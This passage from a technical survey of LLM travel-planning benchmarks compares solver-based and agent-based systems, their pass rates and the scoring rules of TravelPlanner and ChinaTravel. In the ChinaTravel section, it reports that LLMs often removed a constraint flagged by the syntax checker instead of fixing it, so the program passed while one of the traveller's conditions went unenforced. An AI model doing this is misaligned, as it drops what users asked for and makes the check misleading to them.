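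In the third test, Hao and colleagues applied the method to four domains outside travel planning, including routing and task allocation, without worked examples from those domains. These tasks required the best plan, such as the shortest route, whereas TravelPlanner accepts any valid plan. On average, the system found an optimal plan in 89% of cases.

The hardest domain whose errors the paper describes was a warehouse, where a robot has to choose which stations to visit and find the shortest route between them, starting and ending at the same point. The system found the optimal plan in 18 of 25 scenarios. In four others, the LLM created variables only for the stations to be visited, then required the first and last of them to be the starting point. These conditions contradicted each other, so Z3 couldn't return a plan. In the remaining three, the program mixed up the stations' ID numbers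 and their positions in a list, so Z3 optimized the route using the wrong distances. In another domain, two of the 25 scenarios failed because the LLM passed variables one by one to a function that needed a list.

These mistakes all occur in the translation. A contradictory program at least returns no plan, but a program with the wrong distances returns one that looks fine. TravelPlanner mostly hides this risk.

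The tests answer part of the objection by showing that an LLM can write solver programs for problems it has no worked examples of, provided that someone describes the problem clearly and it isn't too intricate. They don't show that Claude 3 or GPT-4 would have passed 90% of TravelPlanner without the tailored prompts, and Amonkar and colleagues' later results with minimal instructions suggest that the models would not have.

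Three of the four researchers soon tried to remove the need for such prompts. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2025) extended the approach to a general-purpose planner designed to work zero-shot, without worked examples for the task.

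## Other methods on TravelPlanner from 2024 to 2026

Hao and colleagues left all of the planning to a solver. In most later systems, the LLM does more of the planning, and programs check its plans, filter its options or score its attempts during training. Several of these systems pass more than half of TravelPlanner's queries, and two pass over 90%. The amount of help varies widely, so systems with similar scores can differ greatly in how much of the planning the LLM does itself.

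### A faster solver

*To the Globe (TTG)* (Ju, Jiang et al., 2024), a system built at Meta, also uses a solver but was designed to reply fast enough for a live chat. An LLM fills in a JSON form from the request, and a MILP solver finds the cheapest itinerary that fits it. The same solver program serves every request, so the LLM writes no code.

The program divides the trip into time slots. Each combination of a place and a slot has a variable that equals 1 if the traveller is there, and "in the air" counts as a place. The traveller must be in exactly one place at a time and can't change places without an event such as a take-off. Booking a flight adds further conditions, for instance that the traveller is in the departure city when it leaves. An "if" of this kind isn't linear, so Ju and colleagues rewrite it with a large constant M. If f is 1 when the traveller books the flight, and u is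 1 when the traveller is in the departure city at that time, the condition becomes:

u ≥ 1 − M(1 − f)

When f is 1, u must also be 1. When f is 0, the right-hand side is zero or less, so the condition has no effect.

To train the translator, the researchers filled in forms at random and had Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, write each one out as a request. They then fine-tuned an LLM to recover the form from the request. The translator got every field right on 92.0% of 21,800 held-out requests. Accuracy fell from 95.9% on requests with four airline conditions to 77.0% on those with seven. Some of these errors occurred because Llama-3 had left conditions, such as avoiding overnight flights, out of the requests, which made them impossible to recover.

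TTG replies in about five seconds, including 0.6 seconds for the solver. Ju and colleagues tested it on their own flight and hotel requests and report no TravelPlanner pass rate. According to *ChinaTravel*, TTG "performs very well" on TravelPlanner, and its solver takes slightly over a second per query on average. Z3 took 38 seconds in Hao and colleagues' tests, though on a different formulation of the problem.

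### Checking the LLM's plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the LLM as the planner and using other programs to check its plans. The LLM writes a complete plan, then one program checks the format and others check the constraints. If the plan fails, the system sends the LLM the original request, the failed plan and a list of the errors, and asks for a corrected version.

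In one run, GPT-4o-mini planned a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach. The checks found that the plan's lodging required a longer stay and that the breakfast on the third day was invalid or missing from the data. The next prompt included both errors. Planning and checking repeat until a plan passes every check or ten rounds have been completed.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-Modulo on TravelPlanner's 180 validation queries in sole-planning mode, using the benchmark's own scoring code to check the plans. GPT-4o improved from 8.3% to 23.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 4.4% to 25.0%, and GPT-4o-mini from 2.8% to 15.0%. An earlier study, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4-Turbo's 4.4% as its baseline. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan,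 Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists LLM-Modulo at 20.6% in its comparison of methods.

Like Z3, LLM-Modulo never returns a plan that breaks a rule it checks, but it isn't guaranteed to find a valid plan when one exists, as Z3 is. Every TravelPlanner query has a valid plan, yet LLM-Modulo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet found none for three-quarters of the queries.

GPT-4o passed 23.9% of queries within ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.3% chance of success, it would have passed about 58%. The gap suggests that it kept failing the same queries, even when told what its errors were.

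In one variant of the loop, when a check rejected a lodging because of its room type, house rules or minimum stay, the program deleted that lodging from the data in later prompts. This raised GPT-4o's pass rate from that experiment's baseline of 21.1% to 36.1%, but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's. Constraint solvers routinely discard impossible values in this way, so the program did some of the solving as well as the checking.

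An evolutionary search works on many candidates at once. It scores them, keeps the better ones, and combines or alters those to make the next generation. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (January 2025), Lee, Fischer and colleagues applied this to plans written by an LLM and scored by a program. The score has to be finer than pass or fail, because early on the search may have to choose between two plans that both break rules. In *ATLAS*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) group this method with others that assume all the necessary information is available at the start.

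### Finding the rules as well as the plan

Choi and colleagues argue that earlier work avoids the main difficulty, which is that a real travel agent has to find both the travel data and the constraints. Some methods get the data in advance, and others, including the SMT system, get the constraints in advance.

The ATLAS system divides the job among several LLM agents. One searches for data. Another lists the constraints, using the request, the search results and its general knowledge of how trips work. A third writes the plan and a fourth checks it, with up to three revisions. If the checker concludes that the data allow no valid plan, a fifth suggests new searches.

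With Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, ATLAS passed 44.4% of the validation queries and 35.0% of the test queries. The same model with plain ReAct passed 20.6% and 19.5%. On the validation set, one round of checking raised the score from 20.6% to 29.4%, and three rounds raised it only to 31.1%. The new searches then raised it to 44.4%, so missing data was a bigger obstacle than careless planning.

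The checker in ATLAS is itself an LLM and can approve a bad plan. ATLAS delivered a plan for every test query, but 65% of those plans failed, and its users would have no way to tell which ones.

Choi and colleagues also ran the validation queries with live Google searches instead of the database, and told the agents which constraints each plan had broken. After three turns, ATLAS's pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9%, and ReAct's reached 58.9%. Because this feedback does the same job as the checks in LLM-Modulo, the 83.9% no longer measures how well the agents discover rules for themselves.

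### Programs that limit the LLM's choices

A program can also apply constraints before the plan is complete. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes down a condition that should hold after its next action, takes the action, and checks the result. On TravelPlanner, the LLM chooses at each step only from options that already satisfy the constraints. The method passed 65.6% of queries with GPT-4o and 61.7% with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small model that passed 7.2% with ReAct.

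The filter's effect is clear in GPT-4o's scores. Of the model's plans, 93.9% met all the hard constraints but only 65.6% met all the commonsense constraints, which is also the final pass rate. Every failed plan therefore broke at least one commonsense rule. Jeong and colleagues note that the filtering does part of their checker's job.

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) divides the trip by day. A coordinator assigns each day a city and a suggested budget, and up to three copies of the same model then plan days in parallel. A program keeps a shared record of the money spent, the venues booked and the means of transport. It rejects any choice that would break the budget or repeat a restaurant, and the model has to choose again. Bui, Li and Liu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the benchmark's 45 training queries. With this model, the system passed 52.8% of the validation set and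 52.7% of the test set. Without the shared record, the validation score was 43.2%.

Bui and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary agents to "constraint drift", in which a model loses track of the budget as search results accumulate in its input. On five-day trips, an agent that planned one day at a time was within budget 98% of the time on day one and 42% on day five. Their own system fell from 99% to 91%. The comparison is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, since a running total is more likely to exceed the budget on the last day than on the first, even if the model keeps track of it.

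The two highest scores come from systems with even more structure. *TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2026) reports 91.1% on the validation set with GPT-4o. LLM agents break down the request and retrieve the relevant data. Rules then build an outline of the trip, starting with the order of the cities and the days in each, and the LLM fills in details within those limits. Once a constraint holds, no later step may break it. The system then makes up to eight rounds of small repairs, such as swapping an expensive hotel for a cheaper one.

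TriFlow takes 22.6 seconds per task, against 245.7 for the SMT system. Chen and colleagues report the 245.7 seconds alongside the SMT system's validation score of 93.3%, but the score is for the version using Claude 3 Opus and the time is for the version using GPT-4 with the JSON form. Z3 accounted for only a small part of that time, so most of TriFlow's speed advantage probably comes from needing less LLM time.

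Behavior Forest, a method by Yuan and colleagues, plans transport, lodging, meals and attractions separately, each with its own decision tree. An LLM proposes options in each tree, and a coordinating step checks whether the four parts fit together and stay within the budget. This step also records combinations that fail so that the system won't try them again, much as Z3 records choices it has ruled out. Behavior Forest passed 91.7% of validation queries in two-stage mode and 94.4% in sole-planning mode. In both TriFlow and Behavior Forest, an LLM makes the suggestions, but the surrounding procedure does much of what a solver does.

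### Training on the scoring rules

Wu and colleagues instead used no such help during planning. Their method, STAR, trains a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the task and then runs it as an ordinary ReAct agent.

They first generated more than 10,000 new queries in TravelPlanner's style. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, attempted 5,000 of them, and its 1,198 successful runs served as examples for the small model to imitate. Reinforcement learning came next. The model made eight attempts at each of about 1,000 queries, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. The reward that worked best added up TravelPlanner's own measures:

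reward = commonsense micro + commonsense macro + hard micro + hard macro + final pass

The Appleton plan described earlier passes all nine checks and would earn 5 points. The version with a repeated restaurant would earn 7/8 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0, or 2.875 points, so the model gets some credit for a plan that nearly passes.

Qwen2.5-7B passed 0.1% of the test queries before training, 19.7% after learning to imitate examples, and 62.8% after reinforcement learning. Giving partial credit in the reward made little difference at this model size, since a model rewarded only for a complete pass reached 60.9%.

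The improvement didn't carry over to seven other sets of questions, which require searching Wikipedia, that Wu and colleagues used to test their models. The model that scored 62.8% on TravelPlanner averaged 36.7% on these questions, down from 41.9% before reinforcement learning. A version trained with a different reward scored 58.9% on TravelPlanner and 42.9% on the questions. At least some of what the best model learned seems specific to TravelPlanner.

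### Why the scores don't form a ranking

The table gives the main results, with the SMT system and plain ReAct for reference.

| Method | Mode | Access to the benchmark's rules | Base model | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT system | Program collects the data | People wrote them into the sample code | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% validation, 93.9% test |
| ReAct | Two-stage | None | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 20.6% validation, 19.5% test |
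| LLM-Modulo | Sole-planning | Scoring code checks every plan | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.0% validation |
| LLM-Modulo with filtering | Sole-planning | As above, and rejected lodgings disappear from the data | GPT-4o | 36.1% validation |
| ATLAS | Two-stage | None; an LLM infers them | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.4% validation, 35.0% test |
| HiMAP-Travel | Two-stage | Training reward; a program also blocks overspending and repeats | Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 52.8% validation, 52.7% test |
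| STAR | Two-stage | Training reward only | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the task | 62.8% test |
| State-Centric Decision Process | LLM chooses from filtered options | Filter removes options that break constraints | GPT-4o | 65.6% |
| TriFlow | Not named; system retrieves the data | Rules and checks built into each stage | GPT-4o | 91.1% validation |
| Behavior Forest | Two-stage | Constraints built into the decision trees and coordination | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 or Mistral-7B | 91.7% validation |
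| Behavior Forest | Sole-planning | As above | As above | 94.4% validation |

The mode alone can change a method's score tenfold. Yuan and colleagues tested EvoAgent, a method that creates several specialised agents, in both modes. It passed 4.4% of queries in two-stage mode, where it had to find the data, and 43.3% in sole-planning mode, where it didn't. A sole-planning score of 40% may therefore reflect a weaker planner than a two-stage score of 20%. Published comparisons sometimes mix the two modes. For example, Yuan and colleagues' table lists LLM-Modulo's 20.6% among the two-stage results, although its developers tested it in sole-planning mode.

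Scores also depend on which queries are used. ATLAS scored 9 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, even though the test set has a slightly larger share of easy queries. TriFlow and Behavior Forest have results only for the 180 validation queries, and any developer can check plans for those queries as often as they like.

Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because repeating the same test can give a different number. Hao and colleagues report 93.3% on the validation set for the SMT system, but Yuan and colleagues got 85.0% when they ran it. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from 20% to 45% after the system refines its plans, but the baseline is 25% in another of the paper's experiments and 10% in a third.

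### Planning with the scorer's rules

Differences in access to the rules are the hardest to correct for. When a method checks its plans with the scoring code, every plan it returns will pass. LLM-Modulo's 25.0% is the share of queries for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a passing plan within ten rounds. As with the SMT system, the score doesn't measure whether the model would have followed the unstated rules by itself, because the program reports each violation.

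Withholding the code for the checks wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer can rewrite them from the list of rules, and TravelPlanner's paper publishes all thirteen. Gundawar and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a description of what each check should do and had it write the code. After minor corrections, its checks worked as well as the benchmark's.

A high score from a method that uses those rules also adds little evidence that the plans are good in ways the rules don't cover. For example, the Appleton trip includes a flight that lands after midnight, but it would pass LLM-Modulo's checks and get the maximum score as a training example.

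STAR is a less clear case. Its trained model plans without a checker, so it must apply the rules itself, and its 62.8% is the best of these results for an LLM without a solver or checker. But the model learned those rules from thousands of scored attempts. The result shows that a small model can learn to plan this kind of trip, but it does not show how well a model would do with rules it had never practised.

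Models without such training did far worse on their own. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 19.5% with ReAct and 22.7% when it could also reflect on its failed attempts, while Kimi-K2.5 stayed below 15%. None of these papers tests a frontier model from late 2026. In their November 2026 paper, Nimasha and colleagues still used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current models may therefore score much higher.

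## ChinaTravel: open-ended requests and constraints written in a formal language

Hao and colleagues' solver result on TravelPlanner prompted a new benchmark, *ChinaTravel*. Jie-Jing Shao and others at Nanjing University and Huawei posted it in December 2024 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They take the result as a sign that tests built from templates and a fixed list of constraints are nearly saturated and hide the hardest part of a travel-planning system's job, which is understanding what the traveller wants.

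ChinaTravel mainly criticizes TravelPlanner for limiting its hard constraints to five fixed concepts. A traveller can't ask to spend at most 1,000 yuan on food or to reach Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day. To add either condition, someone would have to define it and write a new check.

The Nanjing team also measured how often requests leave the agent to infer a restaurant or cuisine instead of naming it. "Local cuisine" means Benbang dishes in Shanghai but Beijing dishes in Beijing, and a family whose children can't eat spicy food needs to avoid Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. Such inferences are required by 5.4% of TravelPlanner's constraints, compared with 78.4% in ChinaTravel's largest set of human requests. When the researchers blanked out the restaurant and cuisine names in correct constraints and had LLMs fill them in, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were both right over 90% of the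 time on TravelPlanner. On the names that had to be inferred in ChinaTravel, DeepSeek-V3 was right 76% of the time and GPT-4o 53%.

### A trip planned by the hour

A ChinaTravel itinerary lists what the traveller does each day, as a TravelPlanner itinerary does, but also gives a start and end time for every activity and the transport between places. The database covers ten large Chinese cities, with 720 flights, 5,770 trains, 3,413 attractions, 4,655 restaurants and 4,124 hotels. That is about 1,200 places per city, whereas a TravelPlanner query involves 244 at most. The records describe real places and haven't been shuffled as TravelPlanner's were, so general knowledge of a city can help an agent.

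Every plan must meet 25 environmental constraints, which do the same job as TravelPlanner's eight commonsense constraints.

| Group | Constraints | What the plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Travel between cities | 4 | Begin and end with a journey between cities, on a real train or flight, with the right price, duration and total cost |
| Travel within the city | 3 | Use available metro, taxi or walking routes, with the right details and total cost |
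| Attractions | 5 | Visit real attractions during opening hours, with the right price and total cost, and never repeat one |
| Restaurants | 6 | Meet the same five conditions as for attractions, and keep to mealtimes (lunch, for example, is from 11:00 to 14:00) |
| Accommodation | 4 | Include a real hotel on any trip longer than a day, with the right price, room type and total cost |
| Time | 2 | Give each activity a valid start and end time, and list activities in order |
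| Space | 1 | Include transport whenever the traveller changes location |

ChinaTravel includes journeys within a city, but like TravelPlanner it supplies travel times from a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out a route. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a route-planning system, avoids both benchmarks for this reason.

### Constraints as short programs

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small formal language designed for one kind of job. ChinaTravel's DSL resembles Python and has 35 functions that extract facts from a plan, such as the cost, type or end time of an activity. A constraint combines these functions with arithmetic, comparisons, loops and words such as "and" and "not". A 1,000-yuan limit on food can look like this:

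```
spent = 0
for item in allactivities(plan):
    if activity_type(item) in ["breakfast", "lunch", "dinner"]:
        spent = spent + activity_cost(item)
result = (spent <= 1000)
```

Suppose a couple's two-day plan includes a lunch for 240 yuan and a dinner for 390 on the first day, then a breakfast for 60 and a lunch for 280 on the second. The program goes through every activity, skips the trains, museums and hotel, and adds up the four meals. The total is 970 yuan, so the program returns true. If the dinner cost 430 yuan, the total would be 1,010 and the plan would fail.

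Replacing the three meals with "accommodation" turns this into a limit on hotel costs. Looping over one day's activities instead of the whole plan gives a daily food budget. The evaluation is scalable because the same Python interpreter runs every constraint, so neither change requires new scoring software. The largest human set contains 100 types of constraint, 85 of which don't occur in the synthetic queries. TravelPlanner's constraints allow only ten combinations.

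The DSL can also express preferences, such as seeing as many attractions as possible. For a preference, the program returns a number instead of true or false, so the benchmark can rank plans that meet all the constraints.

The language can't express anything the database doesn't record. To let travellers ask for scenic routes, for example, the developers would have to add a scenic rating to the data and a function to read it. Someone also has to translate each request before the program can check a plan against it. For the human requests, GPT-4o wrote a first draft, five annotators corrected it, and three of the main developers reviewed every translation twice. They dropped requests they couldn't verify against the database. The researchers say the expertise this work required limited how fast the human set could grow.

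Mistakes in these translations would affect the scores. A sample annotation in the code documentation for *ChinaTravel* describes a total budget of 1,800 yuan, but the accompanying program checks for 1,000. An agent that correctly planned a trip for 1,500 yuan would fail that check.

### Where the requests came from

The synthetic queries began as randomly chosen fields, much like TravelPlanner's. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-V2.5 to write them out in Chinese with varied wording, so a requirement for Beijing cuisine might become a wish to "try local food". The 300 easy queries have one constraint beyond the basic details of the trip, and the medium queries have three to five. The researchers used a heuristic search to confirm that every synthetic query has at least one solution.

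The human queries came from questionnaires. More than 250 student volunteers provided requests between August and October 2024, and 154 of these became the human validation set. A commercial survey platform collected the 1,000 requests in the human test set from November 2024 to April 2025.

In one human-written request, two people from Nanjing want to spend three days in Wuhan, mainly to see its historic areas and eat local specialities. The annotators required the plan to include an attraction classed as a historic site and a meal of Hubei cuisine. To derive these constraints, an LLM has to know that Wuhan is in Hubei and that the database has a category for historic sites. The constraints are looser than the request, because a plan with one historic site and two days of theme parks could pass even though the travellers were mainly interested in history.

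The respondents weren't completely free in what they wrote either, because the questionnaire told them which kinds of constraint the agent could handle and showed them a sample request with its itinerary. Real travellers would probably ask for a wider range of things.

### Scoring plans that could actually happen

The Nanjing team kept TravelPlanner's final pass rate and added a measure called the conditional logical pass rate, because an agent can meet a hard constraint by getting the facts wrong. For instance, a trip can come in under budget if the plan understates the train fare. The new measure gives credit for hard constraints only in plans that pass all the environmental checks:

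conditional logical pass rate = hard constraints met in environmentally valid plans / hard constraints in all plans

Suppose two requests have four hard constraints each. The plan for the first request lists a train at half its real price and meets all four constraints. The plan for the second has accurate details and meets three. The ordinary micro pass rate is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. The conditional rate is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, because the false price means that none of the first plan's constraints count as met.

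The difference can be much larger in practice. On the easy queries, GPT-4o with ReAct met 89.4% of the hard constraints, but its conditional rate was zero because none of its plans passed all 25 environmental checks.

### The first results

The table gives final pass rates from *ChinaTravel*. A dash means that the paper reports no score.

| System | LLM | Easy (300) | Human validation (154) | Human test (1,000) |
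|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with one worked example | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | – |
| ReAct with one worked example | DeepSeek-V3 | 5% | 2.6% | – |
| LLM-Modulo | GPT-4o | 7.0% | 3.2% | – |
| LLM-Modulo | DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3% | 2.6% | – |
| TTG | DeepSeek-V3 | 8.7% | 1.3% | – |
| Nanjing team's neuro-symbolic system | GPT-4o | 60.6% | 27.9% | 11.3% |
| Nanjing team's neuro-symbolic system | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.6% | 37.0% | 23.3% |

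The LLM agents made many of the same mistakes as on TravelPlanner. Some left out the return journey or repeated the same search until they ran out of steps. One kept requesting a bus route in Shenzhen after the tool had responded that it supports only metro, taxi and walking. ReAct with GPT-4o used over a million input tokens per query. Each query cost $2.43, about eight times as much as with the neuro-symbolic system. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, passed 2.9% of easy queries and none of the human validation queries. The language of the requests doesn't explain the low scores, since ReAct passed only 2% of easy queries and none of the human queries on an English version of the benchmark.

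LLM-Modulo, which had passed about a quarter of TravelPlanner's queries, did little better than ReAct on ChinaTravel, even though its checks used the correct constraints. The researchers had to cut the travel data to fit within 64,000 tokens. After three to five rounds of feedback, the models fixed at most one error per round, and the smaller models introduced new errors as they fixed old ones.

### Why TTG stalls

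TTG's results are the most surprising, because it plans with a solver. *ChinaTravel* reports a 91.7% pass rate for TTG on TravelPlanner's validation set. On the ChinaTravel benchmark, TTG passed only 8.7% of easy queries, even though it was given the correct constraints and so couldn't fail by misreading a request.

The trouble arises because TTG represents a trip one time slot at a time. To plan travel within a city, the Nanjing team's adaptation adds a variable for every combination of starting point, destination, means of transport and departure time. Each variable needs several conditions. If the traveller takes the metro from the hotel to a museum at 10:00, for example, they must be at the hotel at 10:00, on the metro until it arrives, and at the museum afterwards.

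The paper says that the number of constraints grows on the order of N³T, where N is the number of places and T is the number of time slots. With 24 one-hour slots in a day, this gives:

22 places: 22³ × 24 ≈ 256,000

1,200 places: 1,200³ × 24 ≈ 41.5 billion

The formula gives only a rough estimate, but the smaller figure is close to the paper's actual count of about 320,000 constraints per day for 22 places. Going from 22 places to 1,200 multiplies N by about 55 and N³ by more than 160,000.

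An itemised count in the paper's appendix suggests slower growth, because its largest term grows with the square of N. That term has seven constraints for each combination of a pair of places, a means of transport and a time slot. With three means of transport and 24 time slots a day, that gives 7 × 22² × 3 × 24, or about 244,000 constraints a day for 22 places, and about 726 million for 1,200. The researchers estimate an average of more than 10 billion constraints per query for the full database. Any of these totals for the full database would be far beyond what MILP solvers usually handle. Only 10 of the 1,065 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection for testing such solvers, have more than 320,000 constraints.

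The researchers therefore had an LLM choose 22 places for each query: two hotels, ten attractions, five restaurants and five stations. They gave SCIP, an MILP solver, 15 minutes per query. It found a plan for 18% of the easy queries. The rate was 23% for two-day trips and 6% for three-day trips. Reducing the options can also cause new failures, because the LLM may leave out a place that every valid plan needs.

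The failure of this one formulation doesn't show that solvers in general can't handle ChinaTravel. A formulation that didn't list every possible journey at every hour could be far smaller. The Nanjing team also didn't test Hao and colleagues' SMT system, which needs search tools that return results as Z3 variables. The team argues that real booking services are black boxes that an agent can only query.

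### Adding one activity at a time

The Nanjing team's own system keeps the division between reading and solving but replaces the general-purpose solver with a search program written for travel. An LLM first translates the request into the DSL, and a syntax checker returns any errors for correction, for up to five rounds. The program then builds the itinerary in order:

1. Rules choose the next kind of activity. If it is between 10:30 and 12:30 and the plan has no lunch yet, the program looks for a restaurant.
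2. The program retrieves the available options, and the LLM ranks them by how well they suit the request.
3. The program adds the highest-ranked option and repeats the process until the traveller is on the way home.
4. It runs the DSL constraints on the finished itinerary. If one fails, it goes back and tries the next option.

The program never has to represent all possible journeys at once, so it can work with the full database. To limit the choices further, it normally allows 90 minutes for each meal or visit. It stops after five minutes, not counting the time the LLM takes.

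The LLM's ranking makes a large difference. When the program had the correct constraints but ranked places at random, its pass rate on easy queries fell from 74.0% to 30.3%. The LLM therefore both translates the request into constraints and guides the search towards promising options, a job that hand-written heuristics do in many conventional search programs. Even with random ranking and its own translations, the system passed 25.6% of easy queries, far more than any of the LLM agents.

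The search is fairly basic. In the published pseudocode, the program checks the traveller's constraints only when an itinerary is complete, so it can't drop a partial plan as soon as it breaks a rule. If the hotel it picks on the first day makes the budget impossible to meet, the program may still try a huge number of different restaurants and museums before it reconsiders the hotel, because it backs up from the end of the trip. It could easily reach the five-minute limit before then.

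### Size and reading

ChinaTravel is harder than TravelPlanner both because there are more possible plans to search and because the requests are harder to translate. To separate the two, the Nanjing team ran their system with oracle translation, in which the search receives the annotators' constraints instead of the LLM's. Any remaining failures must come from somewhere other than the translation. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3:

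| Query set | LLM's translation | Oracle translation | Gain (points) | Still failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 52.6% | 74.0% | 21.4 | 26.0% |
| Human validation | 37.0% | 45.4% | 8.4 | 54.6% |
| Human test | 23.3% | 31.6% | 8.3 | 68.4% |

*ChinaTravel* concludes that translation is the main bottleneck, but these figures only partly support this. On the human test set, giving the system correct constraints raised the pass rate by about 8 points but left 68% of queries unsolved. For 42% of validation queries, the system failed to produce a plan that met all the environmental constraints, even with the correct translation. Those constraints are the same for every traveller, so these failures more likely come from the search than from a misread request.

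GPT-4o's scores also suggest that the search matters a great deal. With oracle translation, GPT-4o passed 12.8% of the human test queries and DeepSeek-V3 passed 31.6%. Both models had the same constraints, database and search program, and the LLM only helped choose among the options, so GPT-4o's rankings were probably less useful to the search.

The gain from oracle translation may still understate how much it matters to read the request correctly. If the LLM mistranslates a request that the search couldn't have solved anyway, correcting the translation doesn't change the score. The paper doesn't include the opposite experiment, which would combine the LLM's translations with a much better search program.

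Tests of the translations suggest that such a program would soon have problems. The researchers removed the place names from the constraints and compared the structure of the LLMs' translations with the correct version. The LLMs matched 93% of the structures they had seen before but only 12% of unseen ones, and unseen structures made up 84% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 matched 64% of constraints that used a single concept and almost none that combined two or more. The comparison is based on syntax, so it may count a correct constraint as wrong if the LLM wrote it in an unusual way. That would help explain how the system passed 23.3% of the human test queries despite the low match rate.

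When the syntax checker reported an error, the LLMs often removed the faulty constraint instead of repairing it. The program then ran without errors, but the search no longer enforced one of the traveller's conditions. GPT-4o produced about two fewer constraints per request than DeepSeek-V3. This may be why it did better on easy queries, where there were few constraints to remove, and worse on human ones.

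Hao and colleagues largely avoided these problems on TravelPlanner because their prompts could include worked examples of nearly every kind of condition. This isn't possible for ChinaTravel's human requests, because most of their structures are new.

### Have solvers caught up here too?

The Nanjing team's ChinaTravel benchmark became the basis of the IJCAI-25 Travel Planning Challenge, a competition at a major AI conference. Its website listed three tracks and two rounds of submissions. The winners' accounts describe two of them, an "OS" track based on natural-language requests and a DSL track based on formal constraints.

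UrbanTrip, a team of three graduate students, won the DSL track, according to Beijing Institute of Technology's *BIT's UrbanTrip team wins IJCAI championship title*. Their system first chooses the trains or flights, which fixes the arrival and departure times, and then plans each day in turn. This order suits a search program because choosing a different train late in the process could force it to redo the whole schedule.

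A team from Ant Group and East China Normal University won the OS track and came second in the DSL track. Alipay Experience Technology's *How a Constraint-Aware Multi-Agent AI Won the IJCAI‑2025 Travel Planning Challenge* describes their approach as "large model + optimization solving". Like the other winning team, they broke the trip into parts, but they also fine-tuned an LLM to extract constraints from requests, including vague or dialect expressions, and write them in the DSL. Separate agents handled transport, attractions, meals and hotels, while a route planner used heuristic optimisation to minimise travel time. After each change, a controller checked the plan against the DSL constraints. Neither team's account gives a pass rate, so it's unclear how much closer the teams came to solving the benchmark.

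In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that their Behavior Forest method scored much higher than the Nanjing team's system, which they reran for comparison.

| Query set | Nanjing team's system, run by Yuan and colleagues | Behavior Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.7% | 85.0% |
| Medium | 66.0% | 77.8% |
| Human | 41.6% | 68.8% |

The rerun scores are higher than the originals, by as much as 19 points on the medium set, where the Nanjing team reported 46.7% with DeepSeek-V3. It is therefore safer to compare scores within this table than between the two papers. The improvement probably doesn't come from a stronger language model, since the best one Yuan and colleagues name is also DeepSeek-V3. The structure around the model, which plans each part of the trip separately, seems to matter more.

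Systems that combine an LLM with search have therefore progressed considerably on ChinaTravel, but more slowly than on TravelPlanner. Hao and colleagues' system passed over 90% of TravelPlanner two months after the benchmark's release. Sixteen months after ChinaTravel appeared, Behavior Forest still failed almost a third of the human requests. It also relies on an LLM to propose parts of the plan, so its score isn't evidence that a solver can do all the planning.

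The human set in this comparison is probably the smaller one, because the Nanjing team's system has an unrounded score of 41.56%, which is 64 out of 154. Yuan and colleagues don't report a separate score for the 1,000 human test queries, which were the hardest for the original system. The poor results for LLM agents are also dated, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all come from 2024 or early 2025. A frontier model from late 2026 might translate the requests much more accurately, or plan more of the trips without a search program.

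## TripScore, WorldTravel and TREK: three later ways to make travel tasks harder

ChinaTravel made travel planning harder for solvers by adding more places to search and including conditions that LLMs struggle to translate. Three later benchmarks take other approaches. TripScore uses requests from real users and scores a plan's quality as well as its validity. WorldTravel fills trips with fixed bookings, each of which limits the others. TREK adds trips that are impossible and needs that the traveller doesn't spell out. Only TripScore tested solver-based systems, which did very badly, mostly because of how an LLM translated the requests. WorldTravel and TREK look easier for a solver than for an LLM.

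### Requests from a travel company's users

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 300,000 requests that users of Trip.com's planning app made in one month. In 39.3% of the requests, users gave only destinations and a trip length. In another 38.3%, they wrote what they wanted in their own words. In only 22.4% did they tick options on a list of constraints, which is the kind of request that earlier benchmarks assume.

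The benchmark has two tracks. TripScore-M has 1,000 test queries that combine real destinations and trip lengths with preferences the researchers add from a fixed list, such as a relaxed pace or a high-end budget. This makes the queries close to TravelPlanner's templates. TripScore-F has 219 test requests in users' own words, including trips built around a meeting and a Harry Potter trail. In both tracks, the system receives the available flights, hotels and attractions in advance, as in TravelPlanner's sole-planning mode.

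A plan has to pass two gates before its quality counts. The format gate requires the right structure and accurate details, using only the flights, hotels and attractions supplied. The commonsense gate covers matters such as opening hours, the order of events and a hotel for each long stay. The score is:

reward = format + commonsense + soft quality + w × preferences

A plan that fails the format gate gets −3, and one that fails only the commonsense gate gets 0. A plan that passes both starts with 2 points and can gain up to 1 more for soft quality, for example by grouping nearby sights and not changing hotels within a city. The weight w is 0.1 on TripScore-M and 1.4 on TripScore-F, so the maximum rewards are 3.1 and 4.4.

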